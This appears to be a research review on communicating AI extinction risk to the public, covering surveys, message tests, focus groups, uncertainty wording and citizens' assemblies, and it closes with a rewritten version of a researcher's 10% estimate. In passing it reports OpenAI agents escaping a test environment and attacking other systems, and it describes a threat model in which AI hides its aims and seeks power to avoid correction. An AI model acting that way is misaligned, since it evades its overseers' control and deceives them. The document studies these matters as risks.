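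A longer warning seems to change people's general opinion of AI more reliably than their fear of losing control of it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little effect. They also gave 100 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic AI risks, and kept the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. Afterward, these readers saw AI's effect on society much more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence on whether they worried more about losing control was inconclusive.

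The result on society is more reliable because Hou and colleagues asked the same question before and after. For safety testing and loss of control, they asked different questions the second time, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the second set on testing invited more pessimistic answers, people would have seemed to lose faith in testing whatever they read. Another 718 participants read neutral articles about AI and answered the same surveys, so comparing the two groups would help to rule this out, but for the warnings Hou and colleagues report only the change among the people who read them.

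### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard University by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

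Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results for the 89 people whose responses they could match. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that outsiders do little to restrain AI companies. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80% (midpoints of 50% and 70%).

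The median overstates the effect. Because the ranges are 20 points wide, the median can rise by 20 points when only a few people near the middle move up one range. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, since 93% agreed beforehand and 96% did afterwards. The share who strongly agreed, however, went from 73% to 85%.

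How much people's views changed depended on how much they had already heard. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

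This is roughly how reasonable people should respond to an argument. Those who had never heard it learned something and changed their estimates, while those who already knew it had less reason to. But the pattern doesn't show that the argument is sound. A fluent speaker with a bad argument would probably also be most persuasive to people who had never heard the replies. The "experts" who lowered their estimates were only two people, both self-described.

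The audience was also unusual. People who choose to attend a talk about AI killing everyone are already interested in the subject, and their starting median of 50% was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the results exaggerate the effect. Some who completed both surveys may have raised their estimates out of politeness after an hour with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also judging the effect of his own talk.

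A control group would have dealt with some of these problems. For example, Kestin and Soares could have asked half the audience for an estimate only before the talk and the other half only after it, so that nobody had an earlier answer to adjust. Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of the book, or of the scenario *AI 2027*, with a follow-up survey of readers weeks later.

### Why people reject the one-sentence warning

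*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study by Rethink Priorities, examines why people reject the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For this study, Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new sample, asked people to explain their answers in their own words, and sorted the explanations of the 31% who disagreed. Some gave more than one reason.

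| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common objection to the statement, that other priorities matter more, is compatible with believing in the danger. The statement puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison but may still want the risk reduced. Others named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43% versus 28%), though Rethink Priorities had not planned this age comparison and wants others to check it.

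Soares argues that a superhuman AI could and probably would kill everyone. This addresses people who think AI won't cause extinction or will stay under control, but it does little to persuade someone who already accepts some risk and cares more about the climate. In experiments by Coleman and colleagues, lowering people's estimates of extinction risk barely changed how much priority they gave it. Raising those estimates might not change it much either.

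People who replied that AI is not a threat yet might be easier to reach. Many of them seemed to think this settled the matter, without explaining why there would be time to act later. They answered years before the attack on Hugging Face, which may since have changed some of their minds. But the reasons people give can be rationalisations. Someone who rejects the statement because it sounds silly, or because she dislikes the technology executives who signed it, may give a more respectable reason when surveyed.

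### Fifteen rounds of best and worst

Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online, using quotas and weights to make the sample resemble the population. They had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They kept the messages as similar in length as they could.

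Each respondent saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They did this 15 times with different sets of four. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), forces people to choose, as a question about voters' top issues does. Each message came up about three times per person, or about 3,500 times in the whole survey.

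The simplest way to score a message is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as best} - \text{times picked as worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

For example, if a message was shown 3,500 times and people picked it as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, it would score 0.17. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

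These scores show only how the messages compare with one another. Every round produces one best and one worst message, so the average score across all 18 is always about zero. The ranking could have been the same whether all 18 messages would have led people to contact their representatives or none would. Last place therefore doesn't mean that messages about extinction put people off, or that people disbelieve them.

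Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything. People may not know what persuades them, as AI Impacts found with its argument about music. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups also give reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In a survey experiment by Menon and Zhang, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, telling people that automation could come soon did not make them more worried about losing their jobs.

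The results also don't divide neatly into everyday harms and remote catastrophes. Inequality, an everyday concern, did badly, while weapons of mass destruction did better, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could pull down the average. A line about AI being "a good therapist" pulled the mental health average from zero to below zero. The existential-risk messages were consistently unpopular with this sample, but other writers might have produced better ones.

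In the study *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling of several stories about AI risks involved an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, even though that story was set in the future and the others came from real news reports. A story about one person may reach people who feel little when they read about a threat to eight billion.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, organisations that campaign on AI risk or help others to do so. They accept that extinction is a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But the result supports the strategy their paper recommends. Part of their explanation for the result, terror management theory, has held up badly in large replications. They ran the test nine months before the attack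 on Hugging Face, and extinction messages might score better now that people can connect them with a real event.

### Telling people about Hugging Face

The research firm Engagious happened to get a before-and-after comparison of this kind. In July and August 2026 it held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script that began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation.

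In the first round, the script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

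The report gives no figures for this change, and the groups were small. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which the groups received much better, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Either change could have made the audience more receptive. Still, a real incident is a likely explanation, because it gives people a reason to reconsider their view that AI is not yet a threat, and another executive's opinion does not.

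### Everyday harms first, or extinction first?

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start with harms people already recognise. Worry about jobs and children could push politicians to require safety tests before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and legal liability for AI companies, all of which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually formed a single cause. But they accept that this might not happen with AI, and that politicians could stop at age limits for chatbots and consider the problem solved.

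The opposite view is that people who believe AI could kill everyone should tell the public so. Yudkowsky, who holds this view, told Semafor, "Will some people be turned off? Maybe," and added that somebody has to describe what is happening and see how the world responds (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). His reason is mainly honesty, but there is also a strategic one. Support that campaigners win on other grounds may not extend to the policies they most want. A worker who fears being replaced may be satisfied with retraining and better unemployment pay, and a parent with a chatbot that refuses to talk to children, but neither measure makes it easier to switch off a system that resists.

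Concerns about jobs and extinction can conflict. AI investment is now so large that suddenly halting development could cause a recession, so someone who joined the cause to protect jobs would have a good reason to oppose a halt. Supporters might also feel misled if they discovered that the campaign had been about extinction all along.

Starting with everyday harms does seem to be enough for some policies. In the first round of the dial tests, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The script used in the second round called for government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation". A campaign for testing could therefore win support without persuading anyone that extinction is possible. But participants didn't have to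 give anything up to support these measures. A campaign to ban superintelligence, or to stop AI development for years, would ask people to give up benefits they can see, which is hard to justify without mentioning the catastrophe the campaign is meant to prevent.

Campaigners can raise both extinction and present harms, since Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce worry about present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with present harms, and to some extent the news has already done so. Americans had turned against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before the debate about extinction became mainstream, as Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But whether this order works better remains untested, because Engagious began with everyday problems in both rounds.

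It is also unclear whether making a remote danger feel personal would change what people want done about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which people used AI to imagine how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. Neither experiment was about AI risk, and one was about science funding. The exercise made both risks feel almost 0.4 standard deviations closer than a text written by experts did, but its effect on attitudes was less consistent. Some participants accepted that patients might wait a long time to see a specialist but did not believe that science funding was the cause. A vivid story about AI could fail in the same way if people can picture the disaster but don't see how AI would cause it.

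## How can AI risk be explained to non-experts?

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted his estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Some articles explaining this claim got the time frame wrong. The summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) put the danger in "this decade", although the article itself gave the right period. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gave the deadline as 2030. A decade from Hubinger's post ends in September 2036. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 amounts to about 22% by September 2036, so the wrong date more than doubles his estimate.

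Writers can avoid that mistake by copying the date. It is harder to decide whether to use a number at all, how to express doubt and how frightening to be. Researchers have studied all three questions, but mostly in climate science, health and official statistics, so most of their advice has not been tested on messages about AI.

### "Unlikely" or "more than 10%"?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives fixed numerical meanings to seven phrases. The table pairs six of them, from a list by Verma, Howgego and Padma, with estimates of AI risk. The highest estimate, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, comes from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The estimates cover different outcomes and periods.

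| Phrase | The panel's meaning | An estimate of AI risk that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | More than 99% | Yampolskiy, 99.99% |
| Likely | More than 66% | Marcus Williams, 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% | Geoffrey Irving, about 50% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% | Hubinger, more than 10% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% | AI experts in the 2022 tournament, 3% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% | Superforecasters in the same tournament, 0.38% |

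If Hubinger meant a probability below 33%, a writer following the panel's rules could truthfully report that he considers extinction "unlikely", but few readers would guess from this that he is alarmed.

Readers also tend to interpret the panel's probability phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intends. The panel uses "very likely" for a chance of more than 90%, but members of the public took it to mean 55% to 90%, according to Grist's *It's virtually certain that the IPCC needs to dump its very likely*. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found the same tendency in 24 countries, where people took "very likely" to mean less likely than the panel intended and "very unlikely" to mean more likely. In an earlier experiment, published in 2009, Budescu and colleagues found that interpretations differed from the official meanings even when readers had the definitions.

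Printing numbers beside the words, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought people's interpretations closer to the panel's meaning and helped them tell the phrases apart. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to do this throughout its reports, and to let scientists give a narrower range, such as "likely (65–75%)", when they had the evidence for one.

Words for probability also differ in what they make people think about. People asked to complete the sentence "There is a chance of flood, because…" will usually give a reason to expect one, such as heavy rain. If the sentence begins "It is unlikely there will be a flood", they will explain why there won't be one. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* warns that the panel's preferred words for small probabilities draw attention away from the danger. Whether a writer calls extinction "unlikely" or says "there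 is a chance" of it, the wording influences which reasons readers think of. People also tend to read a higher probability into the same phrase when the outcome is terrible.

It therefore makes sense to give Hubinger's figure as well as a phrase. This advice comes from other fields, but words are vague about AI risk too. Percentages are less helpful for tiny risks, as the public's answers of 2% and 1 in 30 million showed, but most people can picture 1 in 10.

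Even a correct probability of extinction can leave out what people most need to know, which is how extinction might happen. Someone told only that the chance is 10% can't judge which precautions would help. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about a similar omission. A mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but its planners had not seriously considered whether mainframes or laptops and games consoles would supply it.

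### A number with no margin of error

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to giving any number. He thinks most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, although no such expertise exists. Shendruk also complains that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026).

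These critics are right about the evidence, but without a number, readers would have to guess how likely Hubinger thinks this is, since "AI could kill everyone" is true whether the chance is 0.01% or 90%. It would be better to keep the number and explain what it means. Axios observed that AI researchers may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe.

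Communicators often fear that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. People read estimates of quantities such as unemployment, with or without a statement of how uncertain they were. Giving the uncertainty as a numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number but barely changed trust in its source. A verbal hedge, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, reduced trust more. Van der Bles told the Nuffield Foundation that people may feel misled if they discover the uncertainty later.

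*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) found much the same with Covid-19 figures in an international experiment with 10,519 people. The results also held for forecasts of Covid-19 figures, which makes them somewhat more relevant to AI.

But those ranges came from data, which let a statistical office calculate how far its unemployment figure is likely to be from the truth. Nobody can do that for an estimate of extinction risk. Printing "10% (range 5% to 25%)" would suggest a calculation that Hubinger never made. Reporting other people's estimates instead would be honest and would show how much informed people disagree, though the right answer could still lie outside the range of their estimates.

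Forecasts of smaller disasters could provide a firmer basis for explaining AI risk, because outsiders will eventually be able to score them for accuracy. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Like the chatbots' 10%, these figures are not independent expert evidence.

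### Fear, and something to do about it

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled results from 127 papers on fear appeals, messages that frighten people to change their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which places a typical person who got the frightening message above about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they also described something people could do about the danger, but they often worked without it, and the researchers found no conditions in which they backfired.

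*Threatening communication* reached a stricter conclusion, that threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to act, with an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. This was based on just six experiments, because it included only those that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and that measured what people did. Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour, so the two analyses conflict less than they seem to.

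Most fear appeals concern health. A smoker who fears cancer can reduce her own risk by quitting. Writing to a representative about extinction from AI is easier than quitting, but the writer has no way of knowing whether the letter will help. A pooled analysis found that fear appeals were no better at changing behaviour when they assured people that they could take the recommended action. An AI campaign should probably concentrate on showing that the action works, for example by naming a bill, the committee that will vote on it and an earlier case in which letters made a difference. This advice comes mainly from research on health, however. Dial tests by Engagious showed that people like specific measures such as government testing, but did not show that describing these measures leads frightened people to act.

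The largest test of alarming messages about a global danger comes from climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging concern and action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages that aroused negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%. Other methods worked best for other outcomes, but their effects were much smaller. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it by 2.3%, and writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6%.

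Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a task that took effort: people could check sets of numbers on a screen to earn donations for tree planting. None of the 11 messaging methods made people do more of it, and several made them do less. Some people may have been tired after reading or writing the earlier material. The task is also unusual, and someone unwilling to do it might still vote for a carbon tax.

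If the same is true of AI, frightening messages will spread widely but achieve much less than their reach suggests. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views within days. People who share such a post also spread any mistake in its numbers or dates.

### Should an explanation try to persuade?

A campaigner who wants a law will judge a message by how many people support the law afterwards, while a teacher or journalist may judge it by whether people understand the question, even if half of them then oppose the law. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman, Sander van der Linden, Theresa Marteau and David Spiegelhalter argued that communicators should aim for understanding. *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) lists the comment's five rules: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose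 uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and inoculate people against misinformation by warning them about misleading claims before they meet them.

The rules seem to appeal to people who feel that others have tried to manipulate them. Curry (2020), a climate scientist who often criticises mainstream climate messages, welcomed the rules as an antidote to "propaganda" about Covid-19 and global warming. Campaigners could reply that their appeal to such critics is the problem, because anyone who wants to delay action can use frank admissions of uncertainty as an excuse.

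Two British experiments compared the approaches. In one, which The Communication Initiative describes, 2,928 adults read either a persuasive message about Covid-19 vaccines, adapted from the health service's website, or one that followed some or all of the rules. The balanced message, which followed all the rules, treated vaccination as a personal choice and included side effects and uncertainties. People trusted it about as much as the persuasive message and were just as willing to be vaccinated. In the other, 1,034 adults read about building a new nuclear power station. People trusted the balanced message more, but those who read the persuasive one were more supportive of the power station. In both experiments, people who started out neutral or opposed found the balanced message more trustworthy.

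The nuclear experiment is closer to AI risk because it concerned support for a public policy rather than a personal decision. It suggests that campaigners may lose some support if they give up persuasion, but that trying to persuade may lose them some trust, especially among the people they most need to convince.

The case for persuasion is strongest if the danger is real and close. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, told the L.A. Times, "We need to stop AI now." From his point of view, a balanced explanation fails if it informs the public but doesn't lead them to act. People who dismiss the danger also use persuasion, so a campaign that doesn't may be drowned out. A more general argument is that research reaches people only as a good story in simple language, even if the story isn't perfectly accurate. Horizons presents this argument, then opposes it with the five rules. But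 if AI companies and campaigners tell stories that later turn out to be wrong, they will lose trust that they may need for a more urgent warning.

The approach can vary with the purpose. A campaigner can argue for a law, openly state that aim, and still present the evidence accurately. A journalist or teacher explaining the same law has no good reason to hide the best objections to it.

*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) explains the debate in layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to everyone immediately, such as that a machine doesn't want anything and so can't want to kill people. The next holds the standard replies, and the one after that holds the answers to those replies. Gowers, a mathematician with no special expertise in AI, admits that in a three-hour recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky he offered little beyond the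 bottom layer. He writes that he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular view of the risk, but hopes to nudge readers towards taking it seriously.

His approach would suit the people who told Rethink Priorities that AI is not a threat yet. An explanation can state their objection fairly, then give the usual reply that control methods may take years to develop, and then the sceptics' answer that nobody can design controls for a machine that doesn't exist. No experiment seems to have tested whether these layers of objection and reply help people think about AI, or whether readers give up after the first one.

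### Assemblies and deliberative polls

Readers spend a few minutes on an article, but a citizens' assembly gives a small group of randomly chosen residents several days to question experts and write recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they read balanced material, talk in small groups and question specialists. When about 500 voters took part in one on American politics in 2019, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had most divided them.

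Several forums have now discussed AI, mostly its everyday uses. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use it. They heard about bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres, as well as ways AI could improve services. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus.

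An assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals in November 2025, alongside a survey of 734 residents, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers' summary, the Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, describes people who use AI heavily but have serious concerns about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. This resembles what the American polls found and suggests that such worries are more than a quick reaction to a pollster's question.

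The questions that organisers choose limit what a forum can find. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll that compared 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups. The poll covered a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers. A month later, 503 people in India and the United States joined a forum backed by Meta, Microsoft and other companies to discuss AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the forum's guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question covers whether companies should build more capable agents at all.

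The closest thing to a forum on existential risk was a five-week "AI Risk Inquiry" that the Canadian peace group Project Save the World held from October 2025. The first policy in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) is to stop data centres' use of water and energy from interfering with basic needs. But Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the participants volunteered, so the recommendations don't show what a random sample would have chosen.

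No assembly or deliberative poll seems to have asked a random sample about extinction. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that a general belief in deliberation doesn't settle which AI questions suit an assembly. Forty residents can't work out the probability of extinction when specialists have failed to agree on it. They could decide how much risk they would accept for which benefits, or whether a company should have to pass a safety test before training a larger model. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something similar in 1977, setting conditions for research on recombinant DNA without first resolving the scientists' dispute.

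Assemblies are a poor way to inform a whole country, because only the participants get time with experts. But organisers could test explanations on participants. If they still misunderstand a sentence after a weekend with specialists, a newspaper reader is unlikely to understand it.

### Rewriting the 10% warning

Before rewriting Hubinger's claim, a writer needs to know what he bases it on. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* notes that the 10% is his personal view and not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from present models low. He had set out his reasons in November 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The essay recalls odds that he had given in early 2024 for three ways in which training could go catastrophically wrong:

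- 5–10% for training a model only to predict text, which he has since lowered to 1–5% because larger models went on behaving as predictors
- 10–15% for further training that accidentally brings out a harmful character
- 20–25% for rewarding a system's results on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company

He remains most worried about the long tasks, because money and power help with almost any long-term goal, and a system that had acquired its own goals might pretend to share its makers' aims so that they wouldn't change it. When he wrote the essay, companies had done little training of this kind. The essay doesn't convert these odds into a chance of extinction within ten years, so readers can't check the 10% against them. It does show that evidence has changed his mind before. The rewritten warning could read:

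> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill every human being by September 2036. He considers today's systems low-risk but worries about far more capable future ones. This is his own rough judgement, not Anthropic's view, and nobody can calculate the chance because nothing like this has happened before. His main worry is that companies will reward AI systems for succeeding at long tasks such as running a business. A system trained this way might learn to seek power and hide its aims, and nobody has a reliable way to check the aims of a system cleverer than people. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company, which shows that AI can already escape its makers' control, but not that it could kill everyone. Specialists disagree widely about the risk. Nate Soares,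 who campaigns against building such systems, puts the chance above 50% over the same period. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a proven record put it at 0.38%. People who are less worried expect companies and governments to fix problems as they appear, and point out that AI would need people to build and run things for it in the physical world. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger gave his estimate, and warnings about powerful AI may attract investors as well as attention to his own field. Reliable ways of seeing what an AI system is aiming for would be a reason to lower the estimate, and experiments in which training on long tasks produced deceptive systems would be a reason to raise it.

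The date and the word "will" prevent mistakes that journalists made with this claim. Hubinger wrote that AI "could" kill everyone and then gave a probability. Financial Express combined the two into a 10% chance that AI "could" do so, which literally means a 10% chance that AI is able to kill everyone. The percentage appears with "1 in 10" because the advice from research on medical and Covid-19 statistics is to give a number in more than one form, and doing so adds only a few words.

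The sentence about a rough judgement answers Gold's objection. It is a verbal hedge, which reduced trust more than a numerical range did in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, but no honest range is available to replace it. The estimates from other people partly substitute for one. Soares's figure comes from Business Today's *AI could end humanity in*. The tournament's 3% shows that some estimates lie between the extremes.

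If people aren't told why experts disagree about AI risk, they may put the disagreement down to incompetence or dishonesty, as research on expert disputes suggests. But giving the reasons will probably make the warning less alarming, as objections seemed to do in the small AI Impacts poll. A campaigner may therefore dislike including them, but someone who wants to inform people should include them.

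The attack by OpenAI's agents is the only addition chosen because of a test of AI messages. In that test, which used small dial groups, a real incident seemed to convince people more than executives' warnings did. The sentence about what the attack doesn't show keeps readers from treating the attack as proof.

Experiments on source credibility suggest that the sentence about the share sale could make some readers trust Hubinger less, though others may credit him for criticising the industry that employs him. Readers can judge this only if they know about the sale. The final paragraph has the weakest support. It follows from the idea that a good forecast responds to evidence, but no experiment seems to have shown that people understand a warning better when they know what evidence would change it.

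The text is meant to inform, so it contains no call to action. A campaign could add one, ideally naming a bill and giving some evidence that writing to a representative makes a difference.

The rewritten warning is also well over 200 words, far too long for a headline or a social media post, where most people will see the claim. A shorter version could read: "An Anthropic researcher personally estimates a more than 1 in 10 chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036. Nobody can calculate or check this figure, and others' estimates range from below 1% to above 50%."
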